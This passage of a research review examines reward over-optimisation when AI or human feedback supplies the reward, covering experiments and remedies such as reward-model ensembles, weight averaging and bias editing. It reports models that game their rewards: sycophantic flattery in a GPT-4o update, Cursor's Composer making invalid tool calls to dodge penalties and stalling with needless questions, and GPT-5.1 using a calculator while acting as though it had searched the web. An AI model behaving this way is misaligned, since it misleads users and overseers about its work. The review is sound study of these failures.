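At the start of training, q is typically 0.2 for hard problems and 0.64 for easy ones, so this is 1.9 for hard problems and 0.7 for easy ones. On a hard problem, an empty answer that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded answer in its group, so it has a much larger effect on the policy than it would on an easy problem.

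Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in the judge instead. This is a different Wang from the author of the 12-pairing experiment. One judge scored answers against a rubric (a marking guide), and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if an answer had a chosen feature. The tasks were open-ended and had no answer key, so the researchers treated the first judge's score as the truth. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two kinds of task with four features each, and hacking appeared in six of the eight settings.

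They also calculated an odds ratio for how strongly each feature was associated with successful answers during the first 60 steps, before hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers, and a ratio below 1 means it was less common.

| Task | Feature that earned a bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
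| Following instructions | A fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, hacking started sooner for features that were correlated with good answers. Training on quality makes such a feature more common, so the policy's answers receive the bonus more often. The two settings without hacking were good wishes in instruction following and a fixed layout in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, which would agree with Lyu and colleagues' account.

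The damage also appeared in separate tests. Training without a bonus raised the policy's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On a general benchmark scored by an AI evaluator, the scores of some of the reward-hacking policies fell little, perhaps because the evaluator favoured the same features.

### From answer keys to comparisons and open-ended tasks

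Most of these policies were small, and several experiments left out the KL penalty that developers often use.

| Experiment | Policy size | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou | 1.7–14 billion parameters | Implicit in DPO |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | None mentioned |
| Wang | 0.5 and 1.5 billion | None |
| Lyu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | None |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 billion | Part of the stated objective |

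A KL penalty would probably do more to prevent rare forms of judge hacking than common ones. Lyu and colleagues' patterns made up about one in 9,200 of the unaltered policy's answers, so a policy that gave nothing else would have a KL divergence of at least 9.1 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty would be at least 0.91, almost the whole reward for an accepted answer. Plausible wrong answers are far more common. If a fifth of a policy's answers to a problem are wrong but acceptable to the judge, giving only those answers requires a divergence of 1.6 nats, for a penalty of 0.16. The same β might therefore prevent the rare patterns but allow plausible wrong answers. It could still slow the policy's shift towards those answers, because training does not take the path with the least divergence. Wang's smaller policy had already moved 5 to 7 nats when its hacking of the 3-billion-parameter judge reached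 a depth of 0.3.

Adding a reward model would change which flaws the policy encounters. Plausible mistakes that the AI labeller accepts will appear in an ordinary set of comparisons, and the reward model will learn to score them highly too. Zhou's experiment comes closest to this case, because it trained the policy on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. A rare trick may not appear in the comparisons, so the reward model's score for it will depend on fitting error and could be higher or lower than the labeller's. Exposure might still be a useful guide if the reward model's score replaced the judge's acceptance rate, but Lyu and colleagues tested it only with accept-or-reject verdicts.

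Comparing answers in pairs may make hacking easier. In a preliminary experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the policy exploited the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it judged solutions one at a time. If 70% of solutions are right, independently of each other, then both are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%. In these 58% of pairs, the judge has to choose on grounds other than correctness, such as style. The true share would be higher, because two solutions to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. A dataset of AI-generated comparisons has the same weakness unless the labeller can record such pairs as close to 50–50.

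In open-ended tasks, a judge may have no single answer to commit to in advance, and a critic often has no definite error to point out. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find persuasive or flattering arguments harder to resist in such tasks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for some caution even on factual questions. People who read a debate about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development improved from 41% to 58% correct. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. None of these judges was used to train a policy, so the debaters had no opportunity to learn the judges' weaknesses.

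Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that future experiments on open-ended tasks could replace the answer key with a stronger judge that isn't used in training. Such a judge can make the same mistakes as the training judge, as Liu, Yu and colleagues found when theirs gave high marks to invented refusals.

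## Over-optimisation reported in deployed systems

Companies that sell access to language models train far larger policies than most researchers can, often on several rewards at once. They sometimes discover that a reward was faulty only after the public has used the model. A few have described such faults, but their evidence is less controlled than that from the experiments, and many of their accounts omit who or what supplied the reward. DeepSeek has published the fullest account of a case where an AI supplied the labels.

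### DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies exploited neural reward models during large-scale training. DeepSeek therefore avoided such models for mathematics and programming tasks when it trained R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Retraining a reward model to repair it would also have taken a lot of computation. For these tasks, software calculated the reward by comparing an answer with the answer key or running a program on test cases.

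No such rule exists for creative writing or role play, so DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on comparisons labelled by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The labelling instructions, reproduced in the paper's supplement, were to write its own answer first, use it to look for mistakes in the two candidate answers, A and B, and then consider whether each was helpful, relevant and concise. DeepSeek-V3 then gave one of five verdicts, ranging from A being significantly better to B being significantly better.

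Guo and colleagues collected four verdicts on each pair, with the answers in random order, and kept the pair only if the two answers' average scores differed by more than 1. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "significantly better" as 2, at least one of the four verdicts had to be "significantly better". They also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the 66,000-pair dataset.

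These precautions reduce noise, position bias and length bias, but they don't change DeepSeek-V3's consistent preferences among answers of equal length. Discarding near-ties may have made over-optimisation easier, because a reward model trained only on clear preferences learns larger gaps in reward between answers. Bai and colleagues had limited the range of their labels to keep these gaps small.

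The supplement plots one run in which the policy exploited this reward model. Over about 700 training steps, the reward rose but stayed between roughly 3 and 5, while the policy's success rate on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell but stayed between roughly 28% and 36%. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to systematic errors in the reward model.

The two curves have the shape typical of over-optimisation, but the gold score measures programming while the reward measured helpfulness, so they don't show whether or when helpfulness peaked. Even with a perfect helpfulness reward, a policy might lose some programming skill after hundreds of steps on general requests. A second run of the same length with a different helpfulness reward would have tested this. The plot also doesn't show whether the errors came from DeepSeek-V3's preferences or from how the reward model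 learned them. As with Constitutional AI, having the labeller compare answers from early and late in training would have helped to distinguish these two sources.

The developers' main response was to limit training on the preference rewards, which they used only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. The KL penalty was probably a weaker restraint. In an earlier stage it had a weight of just 0.001, and Guo and colleagues replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, which reset the measured drift to zero. They kept most of those settings for the final stage.

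During that final stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, two tests of general helpfulness judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Its programming and mathematics scores rose slightly. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may reflect training towards the test's standards, since DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. Human votes are better evidence of the finished model's quality. In late January 2025, R1 tied for first place on Chatbot Arena with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental version of Gemini, after the site adjusted for style, though the votes don't show how much the 400 steps contributed.

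Guo and colleagues expect model-generated rewards to become easier to exploit as training continues. They therefore describe large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward as an open problem.

### A judge that favoured length

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from another Chinese developer, MiniMax, describes an AI judge that favoured longer answers over shorter ones that may have been better. The judge compared each new answer to an open-ended request with a reference answer and gave a reward of −1, 0 or 1.

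MiniMax's researchers first tried to correct the judge's bias toward longer outputs before training the policy. They gave the judge training examples with a wider range of lengths and quality, added examples designed to expose its weaknesses, and changed its architecture, but the bias often reappeared during reinforcement learning. They then monitored the policy for outputs that grew longer without improving, and recalibrated the judge whenever they found this.

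Length alone would have been a poor warning sign of over-optimisation. M1's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 68% to 80% during training, while its answers grew to more than 20,000 tokens on average. The extra text apparently helped, and the answer key could confirm it. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so telling useful text from padding requires another judgement of quality, which may also be biased towards length.

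In this case an AI judge gave the verdicts, but the report does not identify who labelled the judge's training data. People labelled the benchmark that MiniMax used to check the judge. The report contains no curves comparing runs with and without recalibration, so it is much stronger evidence that the problem occurred than of how large it was.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common, after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then noticed that these words were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so an average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as an average response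 without that personality.

The Nerdy personality's instructions, which called for playful language, were part of the reason for the creature words. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without these words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

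That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the reward lead or show that the word itself earned the reward. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI wanted to encourage playfulness. Bharadwaj and colleagues' method of rewriting an answer to change one feature would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of the playful tone.

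OpenAI has not disclosed what produced the reward. It may have been an AI judge given a description of the personality, or a reward model trained on human or AI preferences. Among cases known to involve AI labels, the closest parallel is Constitutional AI, where over-trained policies gave stock reassurances.

The increase in creature words spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training these words increased by nearly the same proportion without the instructions. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, and training on one changed the other.

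OpenAI also reused model outputs as fine-tuning examples. Some of those outputs mentioned the rewarded creatures, so training on them made the creatures even more common. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits, but found that most mentions of frogs were relevant.

A KL penalty does little to stop this kind of loop, because it limits drift within each round, but each round starts from a model that has already drifted. Suppose that mentioning a goblin raises an answer's reward by 0.16, that the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, and that the reference policy mentions one in every 1,000 answers. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward mentions one in about 200 answers. If the next round's reference policy has that rate and the reward stays the same, the rate rises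 to one in 42, and after a third round to one in nine.

The loop's effects also continued after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5, which had already started training by then, never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that allowed mentions of creatures only where "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

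It is unclear whether this was over-optimisation in the strict sense, because OpenAI published no gold score that rose and then fell. A single goblin may improve an answer, but goblins become annoying when users see them repeatedly. A reward that scores each answer separately cannot detect this repetition. The same is true of the repeated opening line in Raychev and colleagues' stories.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

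A reward can go wrong in this way without AI labels. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term user feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had introduced a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes in the update included better use of fresh data and of ChatGPT's memory of its users. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes had together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

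The added reward came from users' ratings, while the source of the primary reward is undisclosed. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer at the time, but not that the advice was good. An AI labeller that predicted these ratings perfectly would therefore have encouraged the same flattery. AI judges that rate flattery more highly than people do can make the problem worse, but the human ratings were enough to cause concern on their own.

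OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Results from offline tests were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Those trials relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had used as a reward, so they were poorly suited to finding faults in those ratings. Dubois and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness when GPT-4 judged policies trained on its own labels. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' responses were positive, and later called that decision wrong.

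### Other disclosures

The coding-tool company Cursor trains its Composer model on rewards derived from how real users respond to the model's work. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. This could happen even though discarded examples teach the model nothing directly, because negative rewards make ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely and therefore make other behaviour, including invalid calls, more likely.

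daily.dev, in a summary of Cursor's account, adds that Composer also learned to postpone edits by asking unnecessary questions. The reward in both cases came from people's behaviour, but a rule for selecting the data caused the first problem. Cursor argues that real users make reward hacking easier to catch than a benchmark does, and that raising a reward which truly captures what users want must improve the model. The argument is sound if the reward does capture that. In the GPT-4o update, positive user ratings accompanied behaviour that OpenAI decided was bad for users.

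In a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, and that this accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour at deployment. OpenAI attributed the habit to a bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. The passage does not identify the source of the reward, and a programming error could have caused the habit without any mistaken preference by a person or an AI. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test for what seems to be the same deceptive behaviour, using a calculator tool to avoid citations, which the company had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

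### Missing controls and selective disclosure

The cases came to light in different ways, which affects what outsiders can learn from them.

| Case | Source of the faulty reward | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | AI labels | Falling programming scores |
| MiniMax-M1 | AI judge, with undisclosed training labels | Longer answers without better results |
| Creature metaphors | Undisclosed | Complaints, then word counts |
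| GPT-4o update | User ratings, alongside other changes | Use after release |
| Composer | User behaviour and a rule for discarding examples | Broken tool calls |
| GPT-5.1's calculator use | Undisclosed | Tests based on earlier ChatGPT conversations |

Most of these faults were easy to count or obvious to users. A subtler one, such as the invented platform rules that Liu, Yu and colleagues found by reading their policy's answers, could go unreported in a product. Companies also choose which faults to publish, and they have more reason to explain one that users have already noticed. The number of cases in each row of the table is therefore no evidence of whether AI labels or human ratings cause more over-optimisation in practice. Treating the undisclosed cases as failures of RLAIF because AI feedback is now common would also be misleading.

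None of the accounts includes a full control, a second policy trained the same way except for the suspect reward. OpenAI's user trials had a comparison group, but they compared complete versions of the model, so they could not isolate the effect of one reward.

Testing each change separately does not solve this. OpenAI says it often tests adjustments independently and then combines them, and each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial by itself. In an invented example, a flattering answer starts 0.15 behind a frank one in total reward, and each of two changes raises its relative reward by 0.1. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the best policy flatters 18% of the time before the changes, 38% after either one and 62% after both. A tester who measured how often the policy flatters would notice the first increase, but one who checked only which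 answer it usually gives would see no problem until the changes were combined.

Three changes give eight possible versions of the model, including the original. Training and testing all eight would show which changes mattered and whether they interacted. This would be expensive for a large commercial model, and a company that has already withdrawn a faulty update has little commercial reason to retrain it just to find out.

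## Tests of remedies

OpenAI dealt with the GPT-4o and goblin faults one at a time, after users had encountered them. Researchers have tested more general remedies, most of which address only one of the two errors. Combining or retraining reward models reduces fitting error, while human labels and edits that counter a known bias can reduce labeller error. Stopping training early limits the damage from both errors, provided someone can tell when quality starts to fall.

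### Scoring with several reward models

A policy that exploits a quirk of one reward model may fail to impress another trained on the same comparisons. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to use this idea against over-optimisation in language models. They trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They then combined the five scores in three ways:

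- the mean,
- the lowest score, and
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the price of disagreement.

In a hypothetical example, three reward models score a sound answer and a flawed one. The flaw may cause one model or all three to score the flawed answer too highly.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
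| Flawed, one model fooled | 4.0, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| Flawed, all three fooled | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

If only one model overrates the flawed answer, that answer still has the higher mean score, but the sound answer wins under the other two rules. The variance penalty has to be large enough, because with λ = 0.1 the flawed answer would win by 1.19 to 1.00. If all three models overrate the flawed answer, their scores hardly differ, and the flawed answer wins under every rule.

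Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n tests with n up to 12,500, they saw no over-optimisation when they used the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty. Using the mean score did not prevent over-optimisation when labels were reversed. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a typical single reward model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with reversed ones.

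In reinforcement learning runs of 3,000 PPO steps, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. With reversed labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. With the penalty, the policy had therefore largely stayed among answers on which the models agreed.

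Five reward models take more computation than one, but they can share layers. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single reward model with three output layers gave about the same gold scores under PPO as three full models.

### Errors that every member shares

In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model supplied the labels, so there was no labeller error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

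The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained version were more alike and made more similar mistakes, which makes an ensemble of them less useful. In one best-of-n test on summaries, those chosen by five models with different pretraining beat the starting policy's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for five models with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

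A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons was used as the judge, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate PaLM 2 judge, ensembles still did better, but the judge's scores declined more during reinforcement learning.

Reward models have arbitrary zero points, so when scores from several models are combined, one model's score could be the lowest just because its zero is different. To make the zero points comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the scores of the two responses in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

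Some forms of reward hacking occurred with every ensemble. When the policy was trained for helpfulness, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons. Policies trained for summary quality doubled the length of their summaries, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. All five members of each ensemble rewarded these changes. In the helpfulness data, lists were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour them. The reward models had apparently all made the same fitting error.

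AI labels add errors that all members of an ensemble are bound to share. In the earlier example of a labeller that overvalues length, five reward models that fitted its labels perfectly would agree on every answer's score, so their variance would be zero however long the answers became. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models are unbiased, the expected gold reward approaches that of the ideal policy at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of models. Quadrupling the ensemble therefore halves the upper bound on the shortfall. Shared flaws, however, limit the gold reward regardless of n.

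### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the reward models' parameters instead of their scores, which produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. *WARM* relies on the observation that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model still work well when blended, whereas averaging unrelated networks normally produces one that doesn't work. On a summarisation task, a policy trained with reinforcement learning against the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model.

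The method requires a shared pretrained model, which rules out the more varied ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. It also produces only one score per answer, so developers can no longer penalise disagreement between reward models. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage quoted by Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal, that averaging does not remove all "biases inherent in the preference data".

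A later test in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) supports that caution. WARM and two other robust designs all scored biased answers above unbiased ones. The share of biased answers rose during PPO with all three, fastest with WARM.

### Retraining on the policy's new answers

Gao and colleagues' formula predicted that retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers would help, but they did not test this. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested it over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a fresh 70-million-parameter reward model, followed by a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 PPO steps.

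The best approach was to pool all comparisons collected so far and restart the policy from its original version in every round. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy had diverged by more than about 200 nats, but by the fourth round they stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

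Pooling also gave the fourth reward model about four times as much data as the first. The extra data does not explain the whole improvement, because reward models trained only on the newest comparisons also did much better than those from the first round. However, the initial dataset was smaller than the roughly 2,000 comparisons at which Gao and colleagues' reward models began to do much better than guessing, so developers who start with more data may gain less.

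Wolf and colleagues also tried reusing the older reward models. Averaging their scores or their weights was not clearly better than using the latest one alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score gave results close to those from pooled data.

Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly. A policy that had over-optimised once did not recover when trained against a better reward model, partly because its answers had become less varied. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies worked better on average but did not fix the worst runs. Gao and colleagues assumed that each round would continue from the last, so their prediction may hold only if developers stop each round before the policy over-optimises.

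If an AI labeller replaced the gold model, new rounds of labels would be cheap and would keep the reward model close to the labeller's preferences, including its biases.

### Updating a reward model without new labels

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) update the reward model during reinforcement learning without asking any labeller. Their method, SAVE, adds an output that predicts the reward model's average score for each prompt. It treats answers that score well above this prediction as good and those well below it as bad, and ignores answers close to it, especially early in training. SAVE then trains the reward model to separate the good answers from the bad more clearly.

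They started from a 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, compared with 76.4% after further training on existing comparisons. They also trained new policies against the original and improved reward models. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on two benchmarks that use GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

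| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 31.9% |
| Trained against the original reward model | 51.7% | 30.2% |
| Trained against the improved reward model | 54.2% | 33.9% |

The improved model produced a policy that the judge rated better, though the differences are small. Arena-Hard has 750 prompts, so sampling error alone is almost two percentage points for each figure. The researchers did not have people judge the policies, and they published no curve extending past a peak. Liu, Yu and colleagues had also found that GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same family as this judge, favoured policies that invented requirements for their own answers.

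SAVE is also inherently limited because it uses the reward model's own scores to decide which answers are good. Training on those scores can make the reward model more consistent, but if the model already overrates confident answers, SAVE will treat them as good and the model may learn to overrate them further. Wang, Wu and colleagues saw a related problem in a simpler version that paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Training widened the gap between the two scores even when the answers were equally good, and this version raised the benchmark average by only 0.1 points.

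### Human labels among AI labels

Correcting an AI labeller's bias requires information from another source, usually people. In the earlier example, the AI labeller preferred lists, which gave answers with lists a reward 0.41 higher than answers without them. With β = 0.1, the policy used lists in 98% of answers, although people had no preference either way.

A developer could ask people to judge n pairs that differ only in this way, then replace the AI's lead with the lead measured from their judgments. The human estimate would typically be off by 2/√n, or 0.10 with 400 pairs. At the same β, an error of 0.10 leads the policy to use one format 73% of the time, which is much better than 98%. The accuracy of this correction depends entirely on the number of human labels.

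The developer has to know which feature to check. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe a more general procedure that uses human labels to find a reward model's weak points and to guide AI labellers. They applied it to 40 million public comparisons in two stages. The first stage had eight rounds, each with three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and test it on pairs that people have labelled carefully.
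2. For pairs that the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, find up to eight similar pairs that still need checking.
3. Show several language models similar human-labelled examples, have them label the new pairs, and combine their choices.

This produced about a million pairs. The second stage needed no further human labels. It used the best reward model from the first stage, another trained only on human-verified pairs, and the guided AI labellers to decide which of the remaining comparisons to trust. In total, 26 million comparisons were kept.

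In a one-round test, labels from several AI models without human examples raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Showing the AI labellers human examples raised it by 0.9 points, and having people check the comparisons raised it by 2.3.

In another test, human labellers improved the score more when they had more help. The gain was 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 1.1 points with AI-written notes on what a good answer needed. It rose to 3.2 points when they followed a full protocol and could use search engines and AI assistants, though they still had to make the final decision themselves. A small set of hasty human labels may therefore be a poor standard for correcting an AI labeller.

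Adding the discarded comparisons to the training data with their chosen and rejected answers swapped raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. The original labels on many of these comparisons were therefore probably wrong by the benchmarks' standard.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also ran an RLHF test and a human evaluation, but they measured the separate contributions of human and AI labels by reward-model benchmark scores, which Frick and colleagues had found can predict policy quality poorly. In the SAVE experiment, training the Qwen3 policy against the original 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model raised one benchmark score by 1.7 points and lowered the other by the same amount. This was a small test of one of the smaller models, but it shows that a strong reward-model score does not guarantee a clearly better policy.

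When human labels are scarce, Pukdee and colleagues recommend having the labeller pick the best answer from a larger batch, because each choice gives more information. When labels are cheap and generating answers is the main cost, they recommend smaller batches. They tested this advice on reward learning alone, without training a policy. They also count a choice from a large batch as a single label, although a person has to read every answer in it.

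### Labellers from different model families

Developers can also combine AI labellers from several companies in the hope that their errors cancel. If three labellers are each wrong on 20% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 10.4%. If instead all three are wrong together on 10% of pairs and make independent mistakes on the rest, with the same total error for each, the vote is wrong on 13%, and those shared mistakes account for more than three-quarters of its errors. A policy trained on the vote would have less to gain from exploiting errors that only one labeller makes, but it could still exploit the errors they share.

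The available results suggest that AI judges' errors overlap heavily. Combining judges raised agreement with human votes by less than one percentage point in Frick and colleagues' work, and pooled AI labels added only 0.1 points in the Skywork test. Zhou's policy even became better at fooling all three judges on a panel from other model families at once.

Mixing model families should still help with preference leakage, since a judge's bias toward its own student models' writing is specific to that family. In the closest reinforcement-learning test, Dubois and colleagues used thirteen simulated annotators, all based on OpenAI models, and found no gain that people could see. A much better test would use labellers from several companies and people as the final judges.

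### Removing a known bias

If developers can describe a bias, they can try to remove it from a finished reward model. Liu, Bo and colleagues, whose tests on legal answers exposed a preference for answers with missing caveats, also developed an editing method called HARVE. For each type of flaw, it needs about 20 training pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed version of it.

A standard reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score as a weighted sum, w · h. HARVE takes the pairs in which the flawed answer scored higher and averages the difference between the two lists. This gives a direction, v, along which the reward model mistakes the flaw for quality. For a single direction of length 1, the new weights are

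w_new = w − α(w · v)v.

With α = 1, movement along v no longer affects the score. When there are several flaws, HARVE removes all of their directions together. No other part of the reward model changes.

Liu, Bo and colleagues tested HARVE on eight public reward models, using the three or four types of flaw that each model handled worst. They report that the edited models preferred the sound answer 21.1 percentage points more often than the originals, and 13.7 points more often than models fine-tuned on the same examples. Their detailed results imply larger average gains, of about 24 and 17 points. On other types of flaw, five of the eight models improved and three became slightly worse.

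The best α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5 across the models. Any α above 1 reverses the preference, because w_new · v = (1 − α)(w · v). With α = 1.25, the reward model penalises movement along v a quarter as strongly as it used to reward it. With α = 2.5, the penalty is one and a half times as strong as the original reward. The reversal may help on test pairs in which the flawed answer always lies in the same direction, but a policy trained against the edited model could learn the opposite fault, such as adding needless caveats. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not test HARVE in reinforcement learning, which they list as a limitation.

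Removing one bias can also strengthen others, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes as redirected optimisation pressure. Suppose that length and jargon vary independently, each with a normal distribution, and that an increase of one standard deviation adds 2 to the reward for length and 1 for jargon. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the policy with the highest reward has increased length by 1.8 standard deviations and jargon by 0.9. If a developer removes the reward for length and trains to the same divergence, jargon rises by 2 standard deviations. If the developer keeps β the same instead, jargon still rises by only 0.9, but the policy diverges less and gains less reward. Lowering β to recover that reward increases jargon further.

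### How many human comparisons early stopping needs

Early stopping works against any error that the chosen measure of quality can detect. The proxy score can't serve as that measure, because it keeps rising. A KL limit can stop a run at a fixed distance, but someone still has to find out which distance is safe. Dubois and colleagues used human win rates to find where quality peaked. Their PPO policies did best after 40 to 80 of 390 steps, so a developer who checked every hundred steps would have missed the peak.

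The most efficient check is a direct comparison between two saved versions of the policy. Let δ be the amount by which the later version's true win rate falls below 50%. Human choices are noisy, so the measured fall will be smaller. Suppose that every pair has a better answer, that each rater finds it with the same probability, and that raters make independent mistakes. If two raters agree on a share A of pairs, the measured fall is δ√(2A − 1). The number of pairs needed, with one rating each, is then about

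n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / [δ²(2A − 1)].

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human raters at 60–75%.

| True win rate of the later version | Perfect agreement | 75% agreement | 60% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 390 | 980 |
| 45% | 780 | 1,570 | 3,920 |
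| 48% | 4,900 | 9,800 | 24,500 |

A developer can therefore detect a large fall with a few hundred comparisons but needs thousands to detect a slight one. Dubois and colleagues paid about 30 cents per comparison. At that price, the comparisons in the middle row would cost about $470 with 75% agreement and $1,180 with 60%. Specialist raters would cost more.

Testing each version against a fixed opponent takes more comparisons than testing the two versions against each other. If the win rate against the fixed opponent falls from 55% to 50%, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the later version beats the earlier one 45% of the time. Even without rater noise, detecting that fall takes about 1,560 comparisons per version with the fixed opponent, or 3,120 in total, compared with 780 when the versions are tested against each other.

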